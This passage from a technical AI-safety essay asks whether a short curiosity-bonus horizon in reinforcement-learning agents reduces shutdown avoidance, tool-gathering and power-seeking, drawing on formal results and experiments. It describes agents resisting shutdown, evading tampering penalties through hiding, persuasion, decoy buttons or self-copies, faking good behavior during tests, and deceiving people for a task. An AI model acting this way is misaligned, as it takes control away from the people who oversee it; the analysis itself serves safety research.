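Thornley calls impatience a promising approach but warns that the more impatient an agent is, the less useful it becomes. Separate discount factors partly avoid this problem by letting the designer make the agent impatient for discoveries but patient about the task, so that it loses usefulness mainly in exploration. The task reward, however, still gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

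Other formal results also suggest that impatience weakens an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár proved in 2023 that many reward functions consistent with an agent's training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation, but the proof requires a high enough discount factor. Turner and colleagues' 2021 result on shutdown avoidance applies to agents that don't discount future rewards, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes. A short-horizon agent may fall outside both results, but that doesn't prove it would accept shutdown.

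*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether such theorems show much about real systems. Krakovna and Kramár treat every reward function that fits the training data as equally likely, but Thorstad argues that current systems apply what they have learned to similar situations. Thorstad also objects to another of Thornley's theorems, which says that agents that prefer the button unpressed will try to stop it from being pressed. Being asked to shut down may change an agent's preference, because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful and because the agent may care about respecting human wishes. For example, a dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when told to.

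This objection doesn't help with the curiosity bonus, because a request to shut down doesn't change how much is left to discover. Any willingness to comply would have to come from the task reward or from other training.

A more direct approach is to train the agent to be neutral about how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds and can press a button to extend the game. The trained agents choose the short and long games about equally often, and collect as many coins as they can in either. Thorstad objects that they choose this way however many more coins the long game offers. An agent with a short curiosity horizon still prefers the longer game, but the value it can place on the extra novelty is limited.

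That limit bears on what Thornley calls the key question for impatient agents: whether tampering with the button can always be made to cost more than the agent would pay. If no bonus is larger than B, curiosity can never make survival worth more than

β · B / (1 − γ_I)

With β = 0.5 and B = 1, the limit is 50 at γ_I = 0.99 and 500 at γ_I = 0.999. A designer who penalises tampering can therefore outweigh curiosity with a penalty a tenth as large at γ_I = 0.99. Random network distillation doesn't cap its bonus, so the limit applies only if the designer adds a cap.

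A penalty works only if the agent applies it to every kind of tampering. Thornley points out that an agent trained not to block the shutdown button might still hide its behavior, talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that ignore the real button. A shorter curiosity horizon lowers the penalty needed to deter each of these methods, but it doesn't help the designer think of them all.

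## Does it remove the reason to gather resources and tools for later discovery?

A shorter curiosity horizon removes most of the reason to make slow, resource-intensive preparations for later discovery, but much less of the reason to make preparations that are quick or need few resources. It also makes the agent worse at investigating questions it can't answer without first building a tool.

### What a tool is worth before it exists

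Suppose an agent could build a telescope that brings in an extra bonus of b per step from step k onwards. Today the telescope is worth

γ_I^k · b / (1 − γ_I)

For k = 1,000, this is 0.0043b at γ_I = 0.99 and 368b at γ_I = 0.999, about 85,000 times as much.

A short horizon can prevent the agent from ever starting a telescope that takes 1,000 steps to build. The telescope stays 1,000 steps away until somebody starts building it, so the agent makes the same comparison at every step and declines every time. The same formula gave the value of preventing a shutdown, but a shutdown gets closer whatever the agent does, so a short horizon only postpones the agent's resistance. The agent may well complete a telescope that is already nearly finished, since with 50 steps to go it is worth 61b at γ_I = 0.99.

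The reward the agent gives up while preparing matters as much as the delay. The next table is for an agent that normally earns the same bonus at every step.

| What the agent gives up | What it gets afterwards | Longest delay worth accepting at γ_I = 0.99 | At γ_I = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step's bonus | Twice its usual bonus | 458 steps | 6,904 steps |
| All bonuses during the delay | Twice its usual bonus | 68 steps | 692 steps |
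| All bonuses during the delay | 10 times its usual bonus | 229 steps | 2,301 steps |
| All bonuses during the delay | 100 times its usual bonus | 458 steps | 4,602 steps |

The first row describes an agent that starts a process that runs by itself, such as a long computation. Starting it takes one action, so an agent with a 100-step horizon should do it even if the benefit is more than 400 steps away.

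Some resources also grow if the agent leaves them alone. If the curiosity bonus is proportional to the resources the agent uses, and unused resources grow by a fraction g per step, then the agent gains by waiting another step when γ_I · (1 + g) is greater than 1. The required growth is 1.01% per step at γ_I = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ_I = 0.999. In a system that makes one decision an hour, these rates compound to about 27% and 2.4% a day. A short horizon therefore removes the reason to let resources accumulate slowly, but not the reason to wait for fast growth.

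### The microscope problem

In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze study planners that can build tools for later measurements. The planners try to answer a question at the lowest cost, and some useful measurements need an instrument that doesn't exist yet. Building a microscope provides no information about a cell, but it lets the planner take measurements it couldn't take before.

In the simplest version, the answer is a hidden bit, 0 or 1, with equal odds. The planner has to reach a set level of confidence, such as 99%, and has three kinds of action:

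- A weak probe is always available, costs 1 and gives the right answer with probability (1 + w)/2, where w is a small number.
- A chain of d + 1 building steps has to be completed in order. Each step costs c and reveals nothing about the bit.
- An exact probe costs 1 and reveals the bit, but only becomes available at the end of the chain.

The theorem covers planners that score each action only by its cost and by the observations that could follow within d steps. At equal cost, more information must never lower the score, and an action that gives some information must always score higher than one that gives none, however low the second action's cost. A planner that maximises expected information per unit of cost meets these conditions.

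Such a planner never takes the first building step, for the following reasons:

1. Building changes only whether the exact probe is available.
2. At the start, d + 1 building steps remain, so the exact probe's answer can arrive no earlier than action d + 2.
3. Within d steps, the first building step therefore leads to the same observations as paying c to do nothing. The planner has to give both the same score.
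4. The weak probe gives a little information, so it scores higher than doing nothing, and therefore higher than building.
5. After the weak probe, the chain is as long as before, so the planner makes the same choice again.

Hassoon and Dredze call the third step capability indistinguishability. What it costs the planner depends on how weak the weak probe is. To reach confidence 1 − ε, the expected number of weak probes is at least

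(1 − 2ε) · ln((1 − ε)/ε) / ( w · ln((1 + w)/(1 − w)) )

For w = 0.02, the probe is right 51% of the time, and reaching 99% confidence takes about 5,600 probes. If the planner looks two steps ahead and each building step has a cost of 3, building the three-step chain and using the exact probe has a total cost of 10. Halving w roughly quadruples the number of weak probes needed and leaves the cost of building unchanged. So for every fixed lookahead, there are versions of the problem in which the short-sighted planner's total cost is a thousand or a million times the lowest possible.

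This theorem holds however the planner breaks ties, because the weak probe is strictly better than building. A companion result does depend on tie-breaking. There, a second hidden bit scrambles the weak probe's answers, so no number of weak probes can reach the required confidence. As the probes stop yielding information, building comes to tie with every other useless action. Hassoon and Dredze prove that the planner never finishes, but only if it never breaks such ties in favour of building.

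Random exploration helps in the basic problem, since a planner that sometimes acts at random will eventually complete the chain. It stops helping when there are many useless things to build. If each stage of the chain has 64 useless alternatives and the planner acts at random 10% of the time, its chance of taking the right first building step is at most 0.15% per action. Hassoon and Dredze sketch a proof that, with enough useless alternatives and a weak enough probe, the planner can again do worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

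*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, contains a similar result for ordinary rewards. For any fixed lookahead of k steps, it constructs an environment in which two paths look equally unrewarding for k steps and only one gives a reward at step k + 1. A planner whose step-by-step score happens to favour the other path gets no reward, however often it faces the choice. Here the outcome does depend on how the planner chooses between two options that look the same.

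### What the planners built

Hassoon and Dredze tested several planners on simulated electronic circuits. Each planner had to work out what one of the deepest parts of a circuit did. The outputs were easy to observe but depended only weakly on the inner parts. Measuring deeper parts required tools, each of which required the one before it. For comparison, Hassoon and Dredze wrote CG-Plan, which adds up the cost of the missing tools and the remaining measurements, so it can calculate a tool's value no matter how far off the discovery is.

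| Planner | Signal strength | Useless tools per level | Budget | Worlds solved | Mean cost | Mean number of tools built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step information | 0.02 | 2 | 30 | 0 of 100 | 30 | 0 |
| CG-Plan | 0.02 | 2 | 30 | 100 of 100 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Short-sighted, 10% random actions | 0.02 | 64 | 300 | 10 of 10 | 178 | 13.1 |
| Short-sighted, 10% random actions | 0.005 | 64 | 300 | 0 of 10 | 300 | 24 |

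In tests with fixed lookaheads from one to five steps and chains of one to four tools, a planner with lookahead H solved the problem exactly when the chain had fewer than H tools, as the theory predicts, because the measurement takes up the last step. The shortest chain the planner fails on therefore has H tools, so the chain in the theorem is one step longer than necessary.

Planning only one step ahead did no harm when the weak signal was strong enough. The one-step planner solved 12% of worlds at a signal strength of 0.03, 84% at 0.06 and all of them at 0.08, where it also spent less than CG-Plan.

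The one-step planner's result is encouraging for safety, because it could build in every world and never did. But this is also why it failed all 100 times. A short horizon discourages building a microscope that the designers would welcome as well as gathering a stockpile that they would not. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes both points about an agent that plans only N steps ahead. Such an agent never invests in capabilities that pay off after more than N steps, which is a safety feature but would also put it at a disadvantage in a fight against human opponents.

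The results for random exploration are less encouraging. With 64 useless tools per level, the short-sighted planner that sometimes acted at random built 6 to 12 times as many tools as CG-Plan, and most of them were useless. Designers often add random exploration to make up for short-sightedness, but here it brought back tool gathering without much of the benefit.

More computation can also help a planner plan further ahead without changing its discount factor. Hassoon and Dredze tested a planner that simulates random futures of up to 18 steps and receives a large reward for reaching the goal. With two useless tools per level, 300 simulations per decision were enough for chains of up to four tools, while a chain of five needed 3,000. In a harder setting with four necessary tools and eight useless ones per level, the planner with only 100 simulations built the whole chain in every world but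 never answered the question.

Hassoon and Dredze say these artificial problems don't show how common such chains are in real science. CG-Plan also starts with a complete list of what each tool unlocks, which a real investigator would rarely have.

### From a cut-off to a discount factor

The theorem concerns a hard cut-off. A discount factor leaves distant information some value, and here the difference is larger than it looks.

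In this version of the hidden-bit problem, the agent gets a bonus for each bit of information, and each action takes one step and has no other penalty. At w = 0.02, a weak probe yields at most 0.00029 bits, so probing forever is worth at most 0.029 bits at γ_I = 0.99. Building for n steps and then using the exact probe is worth 0.99^n bits, so building is better for chains of up to about 350 steps. An agent that ignores everything after 100 steps would build chains of at most 99 steps. At γ_I = 0.999, the discounted agent would build chains of more than 1,200 steps.

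The agent accepts such a long delay because it has little else to do. If the signal strength halves, a weak probe gives a quarter as much information, and the longest chain worth building at γ_I = 0.99 grows by 138 steps. A short horizon limits preparation most when the agent has plenty to discover nearby.

This complicates the case for a bonus that fades as the agent learns. Fading weakens the incentive to survive when there is little left to discover anywhere. But if a tool would open up something new, fading makes getting the tool more attractive relative to everything else. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 1/√n for its nth visit to a familiar place, and could instead work for 1,000 steps without any bonus to receive 1 per step from then on. At γ_I = 0.999, it should start work by the eighth visit. At γ_I = 0.99, it should wait for more than 500 million visits, so in practice the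 short horizon still prevents it from doing the work. An information bonus, however, can fall to zero once the agent has learned everything within reach, and then even a tiny discounted value is enough to justify the work. In a trained agent, errors in the value head would probably be larger than that value, so its behavior would depend heavily on chance.

The theorem also assumes that building reveals nothing and earns no bonus, but whether this holds depends on the type of bonus. Hassoon and Dredze note that a bonus for prediction errors gives little reward for a building step with a predictable outcome, while a bonus that counts visits to combinations of tools rewards each new tool at once. With the second kind of bonus, the agent gathers tools at any horizon, much as Never Give Up tried new uses for its keys once its measure of novelty included the number of keys. The agent also gathers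 useless tools, because they are just as new as the useful ones.

An existing test environment could show how trained agents handle the choice. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), an agent can take a small reward at any step or follow another action for N steps to reach a large one. With N = 100, the large reward must be about 171 times the small one to be worth the wait at γ = 0.99, and about 105 times at γ = 0.999. If both rewards were replaced with curiosity bonuses and the large one were 150 times the small one, waiting would be worthwhile at γ = 0.999 but not at γ = 0.99, as long as the bonuses didn't fade or get rescaled during the test.

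### Faster agents and larger steps

How much a horizon of 100 steps limits preparation depends on how much the agent can do in each step. An agent that can write and run a program in one step may do as much in that step as another agent does in a hundred. Suppose a tool takes 1,000 small actions to build. If the agent can do ten of them per step, it needs only 100 steps, and the tool's value at γ_I = 0.99 rises from 0.0043b to 37b, where b is the extra bonus per step in both cases.

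The same problem arises in *MONA* (2025), which trains agents to optimise one step at a time. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on, so a long plan carried out without any such response counts as one step. Very long or consequential steps are hard for an overseer to evaluate.

If an agent makes decisions faster, its 100-step horizon covers the same number of actions in less time. This makes the agent less willing to wait for things it can't hurry, such as a delivery. But it also gives people less time to notice and interrupt preparations that depend only on the agent's own actions.

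If the designer instead keeps the horizon fixed in hours, a faster agent can fit more preparation into it, so even a horizon that seems cautious may leave time for a lot of building. An agent that makes one decision an hour has a horizon of 100 hours at γ_I = 0.99. If it made one decision a second, the designer would have to raise γ_I to about 0.999997 to keep the 100-hour horizon, and the agent could then take 360,000 actions within it.

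### Power-seeking and the discount factor

The investment formula needs a particular tool with a known payoff. A more general theory asks whether agents tend to gather power whatever their goals are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve many different goals from there:

power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over reward functions of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

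V* is the best achievable discounted return, and R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down is stuck in one state, so its power is 1/2 for any γ. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3 for any γ, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

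The discount factor matters when options are far away. Suppose a corridor offers no choices for k steps and then opens onto 100 states, any of which the agent can stay in. The power at its entrance is

0.5 · (1 − γ^k) + 0.99 · γ^k

Two options next door give the agent a power of 2/3. A hundred options at the far end of a corridor give it more than that only if the corridor is at most 107 steps long at γ = 0.99, or 1,078 steps at γ = 0.999. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents may gather short-term power and far-sighted agents long-term power. On this view, a shorter horizon changes which resources are worth having, but the agent may still have reason to gather some.

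Turner and colleagues prove two kinds of result about which actions are optimal. The first kind holds at every discount factor. If everything the agent could do after going left has a matching possibility after going right, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as going left. The match must include the timing of each visit to a state, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have this exact symmetry. The second kind covers many more environments, but only agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. For these agents, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most rearrangements of a reward function. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ close to 1 will accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

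Neither result settles what a curiosity bonus does. The theory gives each state a fixed reward, but a novelty bonus changes with every visit, so the theory could cover it only if the state included the agent's whole history. The theory also uses a single discount factor, not separate ones for curiosity and task rewards. Finally, it counts how many reward functions favour an action, and that count doesn't show whether a particular bonus is one of them. Thorstad argues more broadly in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that no leading defence of the idea that most goals lead to power-seeking is strong enough to support the conclusion that AI systems will disempower humanity.

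A short horizon might also affect whether an agent keeps power it already has. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents are more likely than far-sighted ones to give up a kind of power once they are done with it. This seems plausible for curiosity when keeping a resource has a drawback. If keeping an old telescope has no drawback, even a short-sighted agent has no reason to give it away.

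### Agents that seek only knowledge

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents comes closer to curiosity, because these agents have no task. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. It begins with every computable hypothesis about the world and rules out those that its observations contradict. Orseau proved that it eventually behaves optimally, but only for a certain class of horizons.

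The first version mistakes random noise for knowledge. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by rewarding the expected information gained about which hypothesis is true. They show that the new agent ignores noise, learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, and avoids traps it could never leave. So an ideal curious agent protects its ability to learn even without a goal of surviving.

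How far the agent goes to protect its ability to keep learning depends on the horizon. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines the agent with a finite lifetime m and counts all information up to step m at full value. An agent that enters a trap then loses only what it could have learned before m. If m is always the current step, the agent has no reason to avoid traps or build tools. If m is 1,000 steps away, it has full reason to do both until close to the end, unlike an agent with γ_I = 0.99.

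Theorists who combine knowledge-seeking with a task have gone in the opposite direction from random network distillation. Leike and Hutter explain that an agent that cares more about the present than the future has too little reason to invest in exploration. To make up for this, they build on BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore designed. It works like this:

1. At step t, the agent measures its horizon as the number of steps after which only a fraction ε_t of the total discount weight remains.
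2. It calculates how much information it could gain within that horizon.
3. If the answer is more than ε_t, it explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step towards ordinary reward and checks again.

The threshold ε_t shrinks as the agent ages, so its periods of exploration get longer even though its discount factor stays the same. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 459 steps when ε_t is 0.01 and 917 steps when ε_t is 0.0001. This gives the agent time to complete long sequences of preparatory steps. BayesExp lengthens exploration to guarantee that its average performance approaches the optimum in any computable environment, which is a much stronger guarantee than a practical agent needs.

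All these agents are ideals that no computer can run exactly, and none has two discount factors. The theory shows that information-seeking alone can justify self-protection when the horizon is long enough, but not how strongly a bonus computed by a neural network creates the same incentive.

### Long horizons as a target for regulation

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, want to regulate long planning horizons directly. They argue that the danger comes from agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If such an agent expects people to withhold its reward eventually, it has a strong incentive to take away their control over it when it gets the chance. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal this, because a capable enough agent could behave well until the tests are over. The researchers propose that governments forbid developers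 from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The argument applies to whichever reward has the longest horizon. If only the curiosity horizon were shortened, a capable agent would not become a short-term planner, because it could still gather resources for the task.

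## By what other routes can long-range information seeking return?

Shortening the curiosity horizon affects only the information an agent seeks for its own sake. The agent may still look far ahead for information because doing so earns task reward, because it has a memory and faces the same problem many times, or because designers select agents by their long-run results. A trained network might also generalise from nearby discoveries to distant ones, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

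### Information the task needs

Suppose a task pays 100 at step 500, and the agent has a 10% chance of success. A piece of information that raises the chance to 90% is worth

(0.9 − 0.1) × 100 × γ_E^500

to the agent now, or about 48.5 at γ_E = 0.999. Since γ_I doesn't appear in the formula, the value stays at 48.5 even if the designer sets γ_I to zero or removes the curiosity bonus altogether.

In a per-policy design, the value depends on which policy is in control.

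| Policy | Discount factor on the task reward | Value of the information now |
|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 0.999 | 48.5 |
| Never Give Up, no curiosity | 0.997 | 17.8 |
| Never Give Up, most curious | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Agent57, longest horizon | 0.9999 | 76.1 |

These figures use the task reward without a cap. Random network distillation caps it at 1, so the information would be worth 0.485, still eight times the value of attempting the task without it.

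The agent should also accept a long delay for this information. Investigating is worthwhile if it delays the reward by n steps and 0.9 × γ_E^n is still greater than 0.1. At γ_E = 0.999, that allows a delay of 2,196 steps, or about two and a half minutes in an Atari game. An agent with a 100-step curiosity horizon would never spend 1,000 steps building a telescope out of curiosity, but it should build one if the telescope supplies this information. Building the telescope first is worth 20.1, compared with 6.1 for attempting the task at once.

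*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a general way to separate this kind of value from the rest. The agent's current state includes everything it has observed so far, and the value of that state has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth if the agent had learned nothing since the start. The value of information is how much more the position is worth because of what the agent has learned. In the example, if the agent has no other way to find the answer, the value of opportunity is 6.1 and the value of information is 48.5. If an agent learns a great deal from watching television but none of it helps the agent earn more reward, the value of information is zero.

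Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a reward of 21, or crawl, for a reward of −5, to a bush that has a 10% chance of being a better food source. If a good bush gives twice the reward of the weed, an empty one gives nothing, and crawling back also has a reward of −5, checking the bush is worthwhile only at discount factors above about 0.97, a horizon of a little over 30 steps.

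The threshold comes from comparing the total discounted reward of the two choices. At γ_E = 0.96, staying on the weed is worth 525 and checking the bush about 510. At γ_E = 0.97, staying is worth 700 and checking about 702. The task's discount factor therefore determines whether the caterpillar investigates, and a separate discount factor for curiosity would make no difference.

An ideal agent would assign these values, but Lidayan and colleagues note that common learning algorithms don't account for the value of information by themselves, which is why designers add curiosity bonuses. An agent also has to remember what it finds out. The default policy in random network distillation receives only the last four frames, so it can't use a clue 500 steps after finding it unless the clue is still on the screen.

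Designers can keep a bonus from distorting the agent's final behavior. Lidayan and colleagues give each history h a score φ(h), such as the number of places visited so far, and pay the agent

γ · φ(new history) − φ(old history)

Over a lifetime these bonuses cancel, leaving a constant that the agent's choices can't affect. In one experiment, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. A bonus of this form, based on the number of different levers tried, made the agent try more levers but still let it settle on the rewarding one. A bonus for varied behavior kept drawing the agent back to the useless levers.

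With two discount factors, the bonus terms cancel only if the formula uses γ_I, the factor the agent applies to the bonus. With γ_E, a surplus of (γ_E − γ_I) · φ would remain at every step. At any horizon, a correctly built bonus removes the long-run incentive to seek information for its own sake, but information that helps with the task keeps its full value.

Lowering γ_E to 0.99 would cut the value of the information in the first example from 48.5 to 0.5. It would also cut the value of a guaranteed reward of 100 from 60.6 to 0.7, leaving the agent with little incentive to do the task. If the designer already knows the answer, telling the agent would remove the incentive to seek it without lowering the value of task rewards.

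### Selecting agents by their long-run results

Agent57's meta-controller chooses policies by their undiscounted score. If a policy with a seven-second curiosity horizon finds something that leads to points ten minutes later, those points count toward that policy's score. However, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave the controller only 32 policies to choose from, and it doesn't copy or edit the network's weights. A process that copies the weights of successful agents can select for much more specific habits.

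Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such a process can undo myopia. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more now but reduces the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent should defect if its discount factor γ is 0, but cooperating is better for any γ above 0.5.

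Krueger and colleagues trained agents with γ = 0, and these almost always learned to defect. They then added population-based training, which works as an outer loop around the ordinary learning:

1. Many agents learn side by side for a fixed number of steps.
2. The system ranks them by their reward on the last of those steps.
3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights.
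4. It randomly changes the learning rates, and the agents continue.

The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals between rankings, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward and the discount factor had not changed.

One explanation is that the outer loop evaluates agents over a longer period than their own learning does. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over several steps. Cooperation appeared again, but disappeared when the outer loop counted only one step.

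Population-based training produced cooperation even when it ranked the agents after every step, so a longer period between rankings can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the training also exploits a correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be in the higher-reward situation when it is ranked. A defector gains 1/2 once, then falls behind the cooperators.

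This correlation can mislead a myopic learner even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with γ = 0 and occasional random actions. They started the agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of defecting and losing 1/2. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect.

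Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. An agent that cooperates then benefits whichever agent arrives next, so cooperation no longer improves its own ranking. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten agents and a ranking after every step. In the Q-learning experiment, no run with context swapping produced mostly cooperative behavior.

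Context swapping failed in a simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article changes what users like and who keeps using the service. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed the users more and faster, and context swapping did not noticeably reduce those changes. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the environment became different over time, so the best behavior in one could differ from the best in another. Exploring agents could cause the same problem, because a door that one agent opens in its own copy stays shut in the others.

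None of these agents had a curiosity bonus, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of reward. Suppose designers bred agents with a 100-step curiosity horizon and kept those that found the most rooms over a whole run. This selection would favour any habit that leads to distant rooms, such as saving keys. Selection by task score would favour the same habit whenever distant rooms contain points.

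Ordinary research practice may create a weaker form of this pressure. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a collection of arguments about how short-sighted training could produce far-sighted systems, describes engineers tuning settings as an informal outer loop. It leaves open whether tuning is selective enough to matter. Choosing the best of 32 settings provides at most five bits of selection, which is far too little to specify a detailed plan but enough to choose between general tendencies that training has already produced.

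A designer could block this route only by ranking agents over periods no longer than the curiosity horizon, or by not ranking them at all. Both are hard to accept because designers want the agent that does best in the long run.

### Memory and repeated problems

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) asks whether agents trained only to earn reward will learn to explore. It compares them to a child who plays hide-and-seek with the same friends and checks unfamiliar corners because knowing the hiding places will help in later rounds.

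The agent was a small language model fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of its recent actions, observations and rewards. Each environment stayed the same for a random number of episodes, 30 on average in the main tests, before a new one replaced it. The agent received no curiosity bonus. It used one discount factor within an episode and another, γ_episode, between episodes.

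One environment was a three-armed bandit problem in which each arm gave a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. The other was a gridworld in which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes, and received a larger reward for getting there quickly. In the table, 0 is the average score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best actions.

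| Average episodes per environment | Memory (tokens) | Bandit score | Gridworld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.05 | – |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The agent needed both repetition and memory. With only one episode per environment, it could not use what it learned in a later episode, and it did about as well as chance. It needed more memory in the gridworld, where episodes are longer. In the main bandit test, it beat Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.61.

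When Rentschler and Roberts set γ_episode to 0, so that the agent learned nothing about how information helps in later episodes, its bandit performance hardly changed. In the gridworld its score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, still well above chance. They had expected that exploration would also require credit across episodes.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent was doing something close to Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess of each arm's reward from the agent's current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest guess. When the agent knows little, the guesses vary widely and it tries many arms. As it learns, the guesses vary less, and so do its choices. Consistent with this, the agent's choices varied at first and became more predictable with experience. They acknowledge that they have no theory establishing the mechanism.

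If this explanation is right, the agent with γ_episode = 0 gathered information as a by-product of its uncertainty. It had not learned any reason to give up reward in one episode for the sake of the next, which is the kind of sacrifice that matters for safety. The drop in the gridworld suggests that assigning credit across episodes helps there. Average reward, the main measure, can't fully distinguish deliberate investigation from varied behavior that happened to succeed.

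The results show that an agent can learn to explore without a curiosity bonus. However, the agents also trained on data from random actions, so they never had to find the first reward themselves. The results therefore don't show that memory can replace the bonus in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never finds a reward.

Lidayan and colleagues trained a network with memory on pairs of arms, one giving a reward 10% of the time and the other 90%, with ten pulls per pair. With no bonus added to the reward, the agents learned when to stop exploring, and they tried fewer arms as training went on.

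Clearing the agent's memory between episodes, or changing the environment every time, would block this route but also prevent the agent from improving with experience. Limiting the memory is less drastic, but a designer couldn't choose a safe limit without testing it on the task. A memory of 64 tokens was enough for exploration in the bandit problem but useless in the gridworld.

### Generalising beyond the reward

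A trained network can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

An agent whose curiosity bonus rewards finding new rooms within 100 steps might similarly learn to open doors, collect keys or seek information in general, and keep doing so when the benefit is much further away. *Non-myopia stories* suggests this could happen because a goal without a time limit, such as "find new things", may be simpler for a network to represent than one with a limit, such as "find new things within the next 100 steps".

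Training corrects overestimates of the curiosity return in situations the agent has experienced. Suppose the agent receives a curiosity bonus of 1 at every step in some place, and the value head wrongly estimates the return there at 1,000, as if γ_I were 0.999. At γ_I = 0.99, the training target is 1 + 0.99 × 1,000, or 991, so the next update lowers the estimate, and further updates bring it towards 100. Training makes no such correction in situations the agent has never met, and a capable agent in the real world would meet many of those.

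The coin example shows only that a goal can generalise in an unintended way. Whether the horizon of a curiosity bonus can lengthen remains a conjecture. One could test it by training agents with γ_I = 0.99 in worlds where every discovery is nearby, then offering them a choice between a small discovery nearby and a large one 500 steps away. Both options would need to carry the same task reward, since an agent might otherwise choose the distant one for that reward.

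Varying the training environments, so that opening doors doesn't always lead to something new nearby, would make the unintended goal less useful during training. But this variation can't cover every situation the agent might meet later.

A bonus can also reward distant benefits immediately, without any generalisation. Suppose a designer improves a curiosity bonus by basing it on the value of information as Lidayan and colleagues define it. The clue in the first example would then earn 48.5 immediately, and even an agent with γ_I = 0 would pursue it. *Non-myopia stories* describes the same problem with human judges. If a programmer scores each new software feature by how many users it will eventually attract, an agent that cares only about today's score still has to work out the long-run effects.

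### The debate over myopia

Some safety researchers want to make the whole agent myopic, not just its curiosity. Xu and Hubinger (2021) explain in *Open Problems with Myopia* that an agent that never gives up anything now for a later benefit has no reason to behave well during training in order to misbehave afterwards. Their example is a button that adds 1 to the agent's reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it, so an agent that doesn't has shown the kind of patience that deception requires.

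If only curiosity is myopic, whether the agent presses the button depends on which reward the button affects. Suppose the penalty comes 500 steps later. If both amounts are curiosity bonuses, the penalty counts for only 0.07 at γ_I = 0.99, and the agent presses. If both are task rewards, it counts for 6.1 at γ_E = 0.999, and the agent refrains. The main argument for myopia therefore applies only to plans that serve curiosity alone, and an agent that is patient about task rewards can still deceive people for the sake of the task.

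Xu and Hubinger also describe ways a fully myopic agent could act patiently. It might reason that its earlier selves think as it does, so if it refrains from pressing, they probably refrained too and spared it the resulting loss. A curious agent could reason the same way about a telescope. If it works on the telescope today, its earlier selves probably did too and have nearly finished it. *Non-myopia stories* notes that myopic training should discourage such reasoning when it lowers immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that selecting whole agents could encourage patient behavior again.

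Evan Hubinger thinks these problems are solvable. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), he points to LCDT, a decision rule under which an agent assumes that its choices can't influence any other agent, including its later self. He regards LCDT as a proof of concept and expects the eventual solution to look more natural. Such a rule would have to govern the agent's whole decision process, whereas γ_I changes only one term in its reward.

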